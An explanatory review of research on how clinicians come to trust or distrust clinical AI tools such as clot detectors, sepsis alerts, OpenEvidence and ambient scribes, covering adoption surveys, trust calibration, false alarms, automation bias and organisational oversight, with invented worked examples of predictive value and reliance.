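# Clinician trust in AI tools, organisational oversight and patient safety

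## What are clinical AI tools, and what does it mean to trust one?

Clinical AI tools are programs that help doctors, nurses and other clinicians look after patients by using machine learning, which finds statistical patterns in large collections of past examples. Many provide decision support, meaning they offer advice about a particular patient that the clinician can accept or reject. Others take over paperwork. Hospitals buy and install some of these tools, but any clinician with a phone can also use a chatbot without the hospital's involvement.

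This kind of advice helps a patient only if someone acts on it when it is right and ignores it when it is wrong. Research on these tools therefore covers the people who use them as much as the software.

### Four kinds of tool

An image reader analyses a scan and marks what looks abnormal. One common type searches chest CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung that can kill quickly. The radiologist opens the scan in the usual viewing software and sees a flag, or a coloured mark over the suspected clot. The tool may flag a clot that is not there, which takes time to check, or miss one that is. It also cannot detect anything outside its task. *From resistance to reliance* (Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 radiologists at two hospitals in the Netherlands and Switzerland. One example from the interviews is a rectal cancer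 visible on a prostate scan, which software that looks only for prostate lesions would miss.

Risk alerts use the patient's record rather than an image. The Epic Sepsis Model, which the American company Epic supplies with its hospital records software, repeatedly estimates during a hospital stay how likely a patient is to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the record. When the score crosses a threshold the hospital has chosen, a warning appears on a nurse's or doctor's screen. A low threshold produces many false alarms, and staff who have dismissed twenty in a shift may well dismiss the next alert even if it is right. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more patients with sepsis. A correct alert can also be useless if it appears after the doctor has ordered antibiotics.

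Language-model advisers answer typed questions in prose. A doctor might ask OpenEvidence, the best-documented example, which blood thinner suits a patient with failing kidneys, and get a short answer with references to the medical literature. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early studies, found that the product avoided invented references but sometimes misinterpreted real ones. A reader who checks only that the cited article exists will miss this error. The review also noted that the company updates the product continuously, so test results may not apply to the version doctors use months later.

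Note-writing assistants such as Heidi, often called ambient scribes, record the conversation between clinician and patient and draft a note of the visit for the clinician to correct and sign. The draft looks finished, but it may omit a symptom, list a drug the patient stopped taking years ago, or describe an examination that never took place. Scribes are not strictly decision support, but the distinction is becoming less clear. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI* describes how a scribe might go on to suggest a set of orders based on the recorded visit, which would amount to giving advice.

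### How many physicians use AI

In the United States, the usual starting point is a survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's main doctors' organisation. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reported that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. But the full report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), labels the same 81% "any awareness or use".

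The association showed physicians a list of 17 AI uses and asked which they currently incorporated into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% picked at least one, 9% were uncertain which AI uses their practice offered, and 19% reported none. The 81% figure combines the first two groups. The 38% figure from 2023 includes only physicians who named a use, because that year's questionnaire had no option for those who were uncertain. It is therefore fairer to compare 38% in 2023 with 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026, and TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* reported the 72% figure. Even these figures are not quite comparable, because the list of uses grew from 15 to 17, but the rise is still large.

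"Use" here covers different tasks. The most common was summarising research and standards of care (39%), followed by drafting discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%). Only 17% reported help with diagnosis. The question set no minimum frequency of use, and the association did not check the answers against the software that practices had installed.

Surveys that ask how often clinicians use AI give a fuller picture, though two of the three cited here were run by Doximity, a health technology company that offers doctors an AI adviser. Doximity found in August 2026 that more than 65% of physicians used AI daily or weekly for clinical or administrative work (Hughes, 2026, *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains*). By November, more than half reported daily use in another Doximity survey (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician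 workflows*). British rheumatologists look more divided. *Perceptions, knowledge and adoption of artificial intelligence in rheumatology* found that 23% of respondents used AI daily in clinical practice and 39% never did. Among all respondents, 17% used scribes, mostly Heidi, and 2% used dedicated decision-support systems.

Clinicians who use an AI tool every day may still use it very little. Souaid, Ryu and colleagues (2026) followed a two-month pilot at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, in *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*. Eighteen of the 20 clinicians who answered the first survey reported using the model, and 15 of 17 did at the end. The median was 2 prompts per workday at the start and 1.5 at the end.

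Company logs do not rely on clinicians' memory. A study of OpenEvidence's logs, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026, covered about 950,000 American clinicians. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About 14% of the questions concerned diagnosis, and far more concerned treatment. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) notes that questions outside the clinician's own specialty made up 88% of the total in emergency medicine and at least 35% in every other specialty. It also notes that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. The logs do not show whether the answers were right or what the clinicians did next.

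### How good is the tool?

A tool's trustworthiness is how well it performs for the patients and task at hand, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. For a tool that gives a yes-or-no answer, three numbers describe most of that performance.

Suppose two hospitals install the same clot detector. Hospital A mainly scans patients whose doctors strongly suspect a clot, and one in ten of those scanned has one. Hospital B scans patients much more freely, and one in fifty has a clot. The numbers in this example are invented.

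| Per 1,000 scans | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a clot | 100 | 20 |
| Clots the tool flags | 90 | 18 |
| Clots the tool misses | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 45 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 27% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. It is 90% at both hospitals, with 90 of 100 flagged at Hospital A and 18 of 20 at Hospital B. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag. It is 95% at both, so the tool wrongly flags one in twenty patients without a clot. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, which is 67% at Hospital A and 27% at Hospital B. The software is the same, but Hospital B has fewer patients with clots and more without, so a larger share of its flags are false alarms.

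Working radiologists notice a tool's positive predictive value because it determines how often a flag is worth the interruption. A hospital cannot calculate this value for its own patients from a vendor's brochure that gives only sensitivity and specificity. It also needs to know how common the condition is among those patients and, preferably, to run the tool on its own scans, which is called local validation.

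Language-model advisers fit this scheme badly, since a paragraph about treatment can be partly right, or right but dangerously incomplete. JMIR, a publisher of digital-health journals, described a comparison of models' answers to 100 real clinical questions. Three physicians from a panel of twelve judged each answer without knowing which model had produced it, and ranked the answers on correctness, clarity, completeness and safety. One researcher objected that overall rankings of this sort favour more fluent and conversational models. If so, the rankings partly reflected how trustworthy the answers sounded.

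### Trust, reliance and adoption

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. The person who trusts expects the other party to do something that matters, and accepts the risk whether or not they can monitor or control that party. The definition was written with colleagues and managers in mind, and was limited to parties who seem to act with a will of their own. An AI tool that detects clots has no will, but a clinician who relies on it is still vulnerable. A radiologist who only glances at a scan because the tool didn't flag it will have to answer for a missed clot. In a hospital, though, most of the risk falls on the patient, whom the two-party model leaves out.

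*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, drew on studies of pilots, ship crews and factory operators to extend the idea to machines. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They objected to definitions like that of Mayer and colleagues, which they thought described an intention rather than an attitude. They argued that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only when circumstances allow. For practical purposes, the two definitions can be combined by treating trust as a clinician's willingness to depend on a tool when being wrong would matter. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Reliance is what the clinician then does with the tool's advice, and researchers can find evidence of it in decisions and system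 logs.

The clot detector at Hospital A shows how trust, reliance, trustworthiness and adoption can differ. A radiologist's rating of eight out of ten for the tool is a measure of trust. Reliance is whether the radiologist changes the report when the tool's flag disagrees with their own reading. The tool's 90% sensitivity and 67% predictive value are measures of its trustworthiness, and they don't depend on whether the radiologist knows them. Adoption is the share of the department's eligible radiologists who use the tool, or of its eligible scans on which the tool is used, tracked over time.

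Clinicians can trust a tool highly and still not rely on it. One radiologist told Chupetlovska and colleagues that even an accurate AI would go unused if it took ten minutes per scan. Clinicians can also rely on a tool without trusting it, as when a department requires its staff to follow up every flag. Mayer and colleagues described an equivalent case, in which an employee cooperates with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. If the hospital's computers run the detector automatically on every scan, adoption measured by scan is 100% even if nobody looks at the flags.

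### Trust that fits the tool

More trust is therefore not better in itself. Lee and See used the word calibration for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Their examples of overtrust include the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their examples of distrust include paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

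Calibrated trust rises and falls with the tool's reliability. A single overall rating, such as eight out of ten, is too coarse to capture it, because trust in a tool's flags can fall while trust in its negative results rises. A well-calibrated radiologist who moved from Hospital A to Hospital B would trust the detector's flags much less, because roughly three in four are false there. The radiologist would trust the absence of a flag more, because about 1 unflagged scan in 470 contains a clot at Hospital B, compared with about 1 in 87 at Hospital A.

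Poor calibration leads to two kinds of error. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong, or to miss what the system did not flag. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias as deferring to the system even when contradictory evidence is available. Seven of the 18 radiologists interviewed by Chupetlovska and colleagues raised concerns about automation bias or dependence on AI, mostly for the future, while one expected to become more alert from trying to catch the software's mistakes. A French-language blog post on the *JAMA* study, *OpenEvidence* (2026), argues that the danger grows when doctors ask about fields other than their own, where they are least able to check the answer. This is plausible but cannot be tested with the logs.

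A simple rate of agreement also cannot separate good reliance from automation bias. A radiologist at Hospital A who accepts every flag accepts 90 correct ones and 45 false ones, but the log records all 135 simply as acceptances. Researchers need to know which flags were right to tell the difference, so much of the evidence on the subject comes from experiments with known answers.

### From oversight to patients

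Organisational oversight, or governance, is what a hospital or clinic does to select, test, introduce, monitor, correct and withdraw its AI tools. The usual argument for it is that oversight changes the tool and clinicians' trust in it, that trust changes how much they rely on the tool, and that this reliance affects what happens to patients and how much work staff have.

At Hospital B, a committee might test the detector on the hospital's own scans and discover the 27%. It might then ask the vendor to raise the threshold for a flag, which would change the tool, and tell the radiologists what it found, which would change their trust. The radiologists would check flags more carefully before acting on them. Fewer patients without a clot would then receive blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding. The workload could rise or fall, since there would be fewer flags but each would take longer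 to check.

Any of these links may fail. Radiologists may not read the committee's message, or may read it and carry on as before because the waiting list is long. With a higher threshold, the tool will probably miss some clots that it caught before. In Lee and See's model, the organisation influences every step from belief to behaviour, so a hospital can also change reliance directly, through a rule or a staffing decision, without changing attitudes.

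Oversight can protect patients without changing how much clinicians trust a tool. If Hospital B switches off the detector, its false flags stop leading to treatment that same day, even if every radiologist still trusts it. The hospital has less control over a chatbot on a doctor's own phone. It can forbid or discourage the chatbot, or offer an approved alternative, but the effect of each measure depends on what the doctor decides to do.

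A study that measured only trust would not capture the benefit of switching off a bad detector. It might also count a success as a failure, because radiologists at Hospital B who have understood the 27% figure should report less trust in a flag than they did before.

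## How do clinicians come to trust or distrust a tool, and how does that change with use?

Few radiologists at a hospital like the invented Hospital B would work out that only 27% of the detector's flags are correct. They would form an impression from the flags they remember, what colleagues tell them and how often the software gets in their way. Most research on such impressions uses one-off interviews or questionnaires, which provide good evidence of the reasons clinicians give for trusting a tool but much weaker evidence of how trust changes over months of use.

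### The reasons clinicians give

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 27 studies published between 2020 and 2024. The tools studied ranged from a calculator for blood transfusions to a model that predicts whether lung cancer will return. The review groups what clinicians said about trust into eight themes.

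| Theme | Said to build trust | Said to damage trust |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Earlier use of the system; randomised trials | Opaque algorithms; unclear recommendations |
| Training and familiarity | Training and experience with the system | Too little training in what it does |
| Usability | Watching it work; colleagues' endorsement | Disrupted work; threats to autonomy |
| Clinical reliability | Fit with clinical judgement; less work | Doubts about accuracy |
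| Credibility and validation | Sound development methods | Little testing in other hospitals |
| Ethics | Credible developers; consultation | Legal liability; fear of errors |
| Human-centred design | Recommendations that clinicians can interpret | Fear of dehumanised care |
| Customisation and control | Freedom to adjust and question the system | Bias; fear of losing jobs |

The themes overlap, and some of the grouping is odd. For example, the review puts trial evidence under transparency, although a trial can show that a completely opaque tool works. The review collected reasons without estimating how much each one matters, so it cannot rank the themes, and its table works best as a checklist of what clinicians bring up. Its account of the methods should also be read with care, because Tun and colleagues list interviews as the way of assessing trust in 19 of the 27 studies but elsewhere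 classify two of those 19 as quantitative, including one with nearly 300 participants.

Chupetlovska and colleagues interviewed 18 Dutch and Swiss radiologists, whose answers give a rough idea of what comes up most. All 18 mentioned saving time, 17 mentioned accuracy and reliability, and 16 mentioned the institution behind the software. Ease of use came up in 13 interviews, published evidence of performance in 11, colleagues' opinions in 10 and transparency in 9. The counts partly reflect the questions, because the interview guide covered these areas. They also combine reasons for trusting a tool with reasons for using it.

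### Agreement and false alarms

A clinician reading a scan has no confirmed answer to compare the software's output with, so the quickest check is whether it agrees with what the clinician already thinks. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, doctors who used AI to triage chest X-rays gained confidence in it when its output matched their own reading or the radiologist's report.

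Clinicians can be much more likely to trust a tool when it agrees with them. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read head scans remotely and had access to a tool that detects bleeding inside the skull. About half (33) trusted the tool when it agreed with their interpretation, but only two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

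Clinicians who judge a tool by how often it agrees with them get a biased estimate of its accuracy. Suppose a radiologist and a detector each get 90% of yes-or-no cases right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so they will agree in 82%. A radiologist who assumes the software is wrong whenever they disagree will therefore think it is right 82% of the time, rather than 90%. The software is actually right in half of the 18% of cases where they disagree, which are the only cases in which it could correct the radiologist. The radiologist will also count the software as right in the 1% of cases where both are wrong, until somebody discovers the mistake.

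Refusing to side with the bleed detector may still have been sensible, because its users reported many false alarms. Only 12 of the 65 thought these rare enough to be acceptable, and 22 agreed that the time spent reviewing them outweighed the tool's benefits. In written comments, radiologists complained that the software mistook calcium deposits, or streaks and blurring on the image, for blood. As at Hospital B, so many of the alarms may be false because few of the patients scanned have the condition. Del Gaizo and colleagues did not compare each radiologist's answers with how the detector had performed for that radiologist, so the survey cannot show how much of the distrust was deserved.

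False alarms probably reduce trust more than misses do. Someone has to look at each false alarm and dismiss it, whereas a radiologist learns of a miss only by spotting the bleed unaided or hearing about it later. More of the surveyed radiologists were content with the detector's record on misses than with its record on false alarms, with 28 agreeing that it rarely missed an important bleed.

The trouble a false alarm causes also affects trust. Three of the radiologists interviewed by Chupetlovska and colleagues would accept some false alarms if they could check them quickly and the software caught things a person might overlook. Pulmonary embolism was a common example of such a miss. False alarms can do harm even when clinicians distrust the tool. Twenty of the 65 teleradiologists said frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions.

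### Explanations, colleagues and workflow

An explanation is supposed to let a clinician check how the software reached its answer. If a heatmap on a wrist X-ray highlights the label in the corner instead of the bone, the clinician has a reason to discount the result before knowing whether the wrist is broken. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, clinicians at a Danish online mental health clinic described first trying to make sense of the output, then weighing the risk of acting on it, and then deciding whether to rely on it under certain conditions. Charts of the model's uncertainty helped because the clinicians expected such decisions to be ambiguous. Showing the features that counted for and against each prediction also helped because it resembled their own reasoning.

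The radiologists in the Dutch and Swiss interviews wanted less than full disclosure of how an AI tool works. Many compared AI to an MRI scanner, whose physics they understand well enough to notice when something has gone wrong. Most accepted that they might not follow an algorithm's technical details even if the developer supplied them. How much clinicians want explanations does not show whether explanations make their decisions more accurate.

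Clinicians can also learn about a tool from colleagues and institutions. A respected colleague who has used a detector for a year has seen far more of its flags than a newcomer, so it is reasonable to give that opinion weight. But it may not apply at another hospital. Praise from a radiologist at Hospital A, where two-thirds of flags are correct, would mislead a radiologist at Hospital B. A senior cardiologist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* wanted evidence that a tool worked on the hospital's own patients, and participants in that study also looked for their institution's endorsement. Chupetlovska and colleagues reported a preference for universities and non-commercial developers over private companies. Two of their radiologists said that a good reputation might persuade them to try a system, but that its accuracy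 would decide whether they kept it.

Fit with workflow affects trust less directly, because saving time doesn't show that a tool is right. But a clinician who finds the software slow will open it less often and see fewer of its successes. Late results damage trust more. In seven written comments, teleradiologists complained that the bleed detector's output was delayed or missing when they needed it. A flag that arrives after the radiologist has signed the report can leave a record of disagreement with the tool. One respondent feared that the tool could "frame" the radiologist, and 21 of the 65 respondents felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it.

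### Trust for which patient?

Clinicians' trust in a tool also depends on the patient. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 doctors, nurses and other clinicians at Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments. They asked how much respondents would trust AI recommendations for four kinds of patient. For a stable patient on an ordinary ward, 43 (75%) somewhat or strongly trusted AI, compared with 27 (47%) for a ward patient who was getting worse, and 25 (44%) each for a critically ill patient in intensive care and an emergency patient without a diagnosis.

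With 57 people, the percentages are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 85% for the stable patient and from 32% to 57% for the intensive-care patient. These intervals account only for chance in random sampling, but the sample was not random. The researchers recruited through mailing lists, flyers, meetings and word of mouth, and do not know how many people saw the invitation. Clinicians with strong feelings for or against AI may have been more likely to respond.

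The difference between patients is better supported, because the same people rated all four. AI was trusted by 43 respondents for the stable patient and 25 for the one in intensive care, so at least 18 trusted it for the first but not the second. Statistical tests support a difference between the stable patient and each of the other three, but not among those three. The survey therefore suggests that trust drops once, when a patient is no longer stable, rather than falling steadily as severity increases.

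These are also mostly expectations, because the patients were hypothetical and 35 of the 57 respondents had never used AI in clinical practice. Darla and colleagues checked whether those who had used it were more likely to trust it for the stable patient. The odds ratio was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 2.69, which is compatible with experience greatly lowering the odds of trust or more than doubling them. The sample was so small that it provides almost no evidence about how experience affects trust.

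The survey question behind the 75% and the 44% combined severity with difficulty, so the figures may not simply show that clinicians want more human judgement when more is at stake. In an exercise within the same study, the researchers took five doctors and advanced practice providers (nurse practitioners and similar staff) through an imagined case of septic shock. The five were sceptical of AI for routine steps, such as the first dose of fluids, and more open to it for harder choices, such as which drug to use to raise blood pressure. Perhaps they saw little need for help with a step that already follows a protocol. Five people are too few for a firm conclusion, and difficulty seems to have had the opposite effect on one Swedish breast radiologist quoted in *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, who trusted AI on easy cases and much less when the breast tissue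 was hard to assess.

### One tool in Brisbane, before and after

In *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) studied the introduction of a commercial AI tool at a large public hospital in Brisbane, Australia. The tool analysed CT scans, marked possible abnormalities and added its own sets of images to the scan. Four radiologists had tried it in 2021 and reported good experiences. The researchers interviewed staff involved in chest CT, including consultant radiologists, registrars (radiologists in training) and radiographers (who take the scans). They held interviews in the 12 months before deployment, during the eight-week rollout and in the 12 months afterwards, and coded every remark about what hindered or helped use of the tool.

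Before deployment, the staff were willing to use the AI. One registrar thought it would be almost negligent not to look at its output, and consultants hoped the tool would ease the registrars' workload. Their doubts were mainly about the hospital. Some expected little support with a new system, as with earlier ones, and one consultant knew of no way to report problems.

The rollout confirmed these concerns. A registrar remembered one meeting to announce the tool, but no training as such. A radiographer later said that the team had not told most of the radiographers about it. Radiologists found unfamiliar images at the end of each scan and did not always know what to do with them. The software, whose method one registrar called a "splatter approach", marked things that were not nodules, and readers had to go back to the original scan for each mark.

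By the final period, radiologists were divided over the software. Some looked for nodules themselves and then compared their findings with the software's, or used it as a checklist in complicated cases. Others ignored it. One consultant complained that it had circled faeces in the bowel, and another compared it to a registrar full of clever ideas that are all wrong. A third consultant had held back finished reports for hours in case the AI's output arrived after sign-off.

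The counts of coded remarks should be interpreted cautiously as a measure of clinicians' trust or distrust. The rates per interview in the table are the published totals divided by the number of interviews.

| | Before | Rollout | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 16 | 9 | 18 |
| Barriers | 56 | 55 | 82 |
| Enablers | 18 | 14 | 33 |
| Barriers per interview | 3.5 | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| Enablers per interview | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
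| Barriers that concerned the organisation | 46% | 25% | 22% |
| Barriers that concerned the technology | 21% | 56% | 50% |

The total number of barriers was highest after deployment, but the number per interview peaked during the rollout. Neither measure shows how individuals' opinions changed, because only nine people took part in more than one period. Staff rotated through the department, and Naicker and colleagues treated each interview as a separate data point, so differences between periods may simply reflect which staff were there at the time. The shift in subject from the hospital's preparations to the software's performance is easier to believe, since it matches what the interviewees described and staff could not have complained about the software's output before seeing it.

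Naicker and colleagues conclude that false alarms and poor communication eroded trust early, and that the mistrust lasted even after the software improved. The interviews support the first claim well. The second is harder to establish, because the study's own results describe problems with accuracy, reliability and speed as unresolved after deployment. The researchers also didn't track the software's error rate or ask participants to score their trust. Some radiologists may have been judging a better tool by a bad first impression, while others were still seeing false alarms, such as circled faeces. The difference matters to hospitals because a better version of the software should win over radiologists who still see errors, but might not change the minds of those held back by a first impression.

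Staffing in the department had also improved and the backlog of unread scans had shrunk, so the department had less need for the tool. Some of the loss of enthusiasm may therefore have had little to do with trust.

### Trust measured more than once

Experiments can measure the same people's trust repeatedly, though so far mostly within a single sitting. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) describes an online study in which 40 qualified radiographers and 54 students judged X-rays of the arm and hand. Each participant received three examinations, drawn at random from 21. They judged the images unaided, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and then its verdict with a percentage for its confidence. They rated their trust from 0 to 5 before starting, after each examination and at the end.

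| Mean trust, 0 to 5 | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified radiographers | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Students | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

The AI had done well on laboratory test images, but it was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations (57%). In one, it missed an abnormality while reporting 99.3% confidence. Nobody told the participants which of the AI's verdicts were correct, so they presumably noticed when it disagreed with their own reading or when its heatmaps highlighted strange places. Well-calibrated trust would fall with use of a tool that was so often wrong on a yes-or-no question.

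Only 34 of the 40 radiographers who gave a rating at the start also gave one at the end, as did 44 of the 54 students. Losing the most trusting participants would have lowered the average without anyone changing their mind, but it cannot account for the whole fall. Even if all six missing radiographers had started with the maximum score of 5, the other 34 would have started at about 3.7 on average, still well above the 3.2 at the end. Under the same assumption, the remaining students would have started at about 3.9 and ended at 3.4. It is equally possible that people left because they had lost patience with the AI, in which case the true fall was larger.

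The starting score is a bigger problem. Participants gave it before they had seen this AI do anything, so it can only have reflected a general expectation, whereas they gave the later scores after watching a poor tool at work. The fall from 3.9 to 3.0 is therefore partly due to a change in what they were rating. The session also took about 15 minutes, often on a phone, so Rainey and colleagues captured a first encounter. The Brisbane radiologists were at roughly the same stage when they were opening the extra images and wondering what the images were.

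*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an experiment with 59 nurses and 9 physicians, recruited through a paid survey company. Each participant was randomly assigned to one of two series of 21 invented cases, and rated their trust in the AI's advice on each case from 1 to 7 before learning whether it was right. In both series, the first four recommendations were correct and the fifth was wrong. Average trust fell to about 3.5 at the fifth case; in one series, it had been 5.4 at the fourth. Since participants gave their ratings before the feedback, they must have been reacting to the advice itself, which presumably looked implausible.

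After that, trust declined in the first series by an average of 0.056 points per case, or about one point over the whole sequence, but did not decline in the second. The two series had different cases and placed the later errors differently, and only the second had a time limit, so we cannot tell from this design which of these differences mattered. People who trusted the AI more on one case also tended to trust it more on the next. This may be because they remembered how the tool had been doing, or because some people give higher ratings than others. Choudhury and colleagues are careful not to choose between the two explanations.

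### Why other studies find trust rising

Findings on trust in AI look more positive across the wider literature than in Brisbane and the radiography experiment, where trust declined. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Of the 57 that measured trust, 28 reported an increase in trust, confidence or willingness to adopt the system.

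The criteria for grouping the 28 studies explain much of the apparent conflict. In each study, working with an AI system was associated with higher reported trust, greater confidence in one's own decisions, more willingness to use the system or a better opinion of its usefulness. The studies did not have to measure the same people twice. A study could qualify because clinicians gave higher ratings when the software displayed explanations or information about its performance. That finding concerns the software's design, and trust in either version could still fall over the following year.

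The tools also differ, and so do people's expectations of them. A sceptic who uses a good tool should come to trust it more. Rainey and colleagues' participants initially rated their trust at around 4 out of 5 and then used an AI that was wrong on nine of 21 examinations, so their trust was very likely to fall. A rise in trust in one study and a fall in another can both bring trust closer to the level the tool's performance justifies.

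It is mostly unknown whether the rises in trust were deserved, because 41 of the 57 studies relied at least partly on clinicians' own ratings and only six used a measure that compared trust with whether the AI was right. Strong and colleagues warn against reading higher reported trust as evidence that clinicians rely on AI appropriately. Their categories overlap, so a study that reported rising trust could also be among the 10 that found over-reliance or other harmful effects. Some studies described trust collapsing after an error even though the tool was performing within its expected range. The tally also gives a pilot with a dozen participants the same weight as a large trial, so finding rising trust in 28 of 57 studies does not mean that trust rises about half the time.

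There is some evidence that clinicians' trust in a tool rises over months of use, though nearly all of it depends on memory. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* reports that clinicians at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, recalled their early scepticism and fear giving way to trust with training, help from colleagues and easier software. *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence* asked 78 clinicians and 13 radiologists about AI that reads chest X-rays. Each used a slider from −50 to +50 to mark how their view of AI-based medical devices had changed since they began using it. Both groups averaged about +28, and at least three-quarters of the clinicians marked an improvement of 15 points or more. But they answered only once, looking back, and people who have come to like a tool may remember having been more doubtful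 than they were.

Few studies return to the same clinicians after months of use. *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board* comes close. It concerns software that helps cancer specialists settle on a diagnosis and treatment plan. The researchers surveyed a group of 37 doctors after three months and again after six. At three months, 27 of the 35 who answered gave the software one of the top two marks out of five for its help with diagnosis. The questions covered usefulness, convenience and whether the doctors would recommend the software to colleagues, which are close to trust but not the same as it.

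The researchers understandably chose not to ask for opinions at the start, because the doctors were still learning to use the software. But this leaves out the early weeks, when the Brisbane radiologists seem to have become disillusioned with their software. At three months, a doctor who began with high hopes and lost them in the first month would look the same as one who never had any.

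## Does trust lead clinicians to better decisions?

A clinician's trust in an AI tool affects patients only through the advice the clinician follows. Clinicians who dislike AI seem to follow less of its advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, and in two of them people with negative attitudes to AI agreed with its recommendations less often. However, none of the studies tested whether clinicians' initial attitudes affected how well they performed with the AI, and only five measured attitudes, decisions and performance together.

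### Two rates

Advice can be right or wrong, and a clinician can accept or reject it, which gives four possible results.

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Benefit from the tool | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias | Error caught |

The first row gives the share of correct advice that the clinician accepts, and the second gives the share of wrong advice that the clinician rejects. A clinician who accepts everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who ignores the tool scores the reverse.

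In an invented example, two doctors, Shah and Lind, answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions with help from software that is right on 80 of them. Each doctor accepts the software's advice on 70 questions.

| | Shah | Lind |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 68 of 80 (85%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Wrong advice rejected | 18 of 20 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Total advice accepted | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong decisions | 14 | 38 |

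Lind makes nearly three times as many mistakes as Shah. Lind accepts right and wrong advice equally often, and would have made only 20 mistakes by accepting all of it. Shah makes fewer mistakes than the software alone, because Shah catches 18 of its errors and rejects only 12 pieces of good advice.

The same comparison works for any yes-or-no tool. If the tool is right in a share *p* of cases, and the clinician accepts a share *a* of correct advice and rejects a share *r* of wrong advice, the clinician's accuracy is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*. This exceeds the tool's own accuracy only when (1 − *p*)*r* is greater than *p*(1 − *a*), that is, when the clinician corrects more errors than they introduce. For open questions, such as what is causing a patient's fever, a clinician who rejects wrong advice still has to find the right answer.

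Greater trust in a tool as a whole will tend to make clinicians accept more of its good advice but reject less of its bad advice. To improve on both, clinicians need to be able to tell good advice from bad.

### Following wrong advice

In an influential 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed how hard that can be. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what a patient needs next. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a grade that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten grades were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

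| Radiologists | Number | Correct grades with right advice | Correct grades with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82% | 46% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports the group sizes and says the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in practice. The three groups performed almost identically when the AI's advice was correct, so a hospital that tested the system only on those cases would have seen almost no difference between its least and most experienced radiologists.

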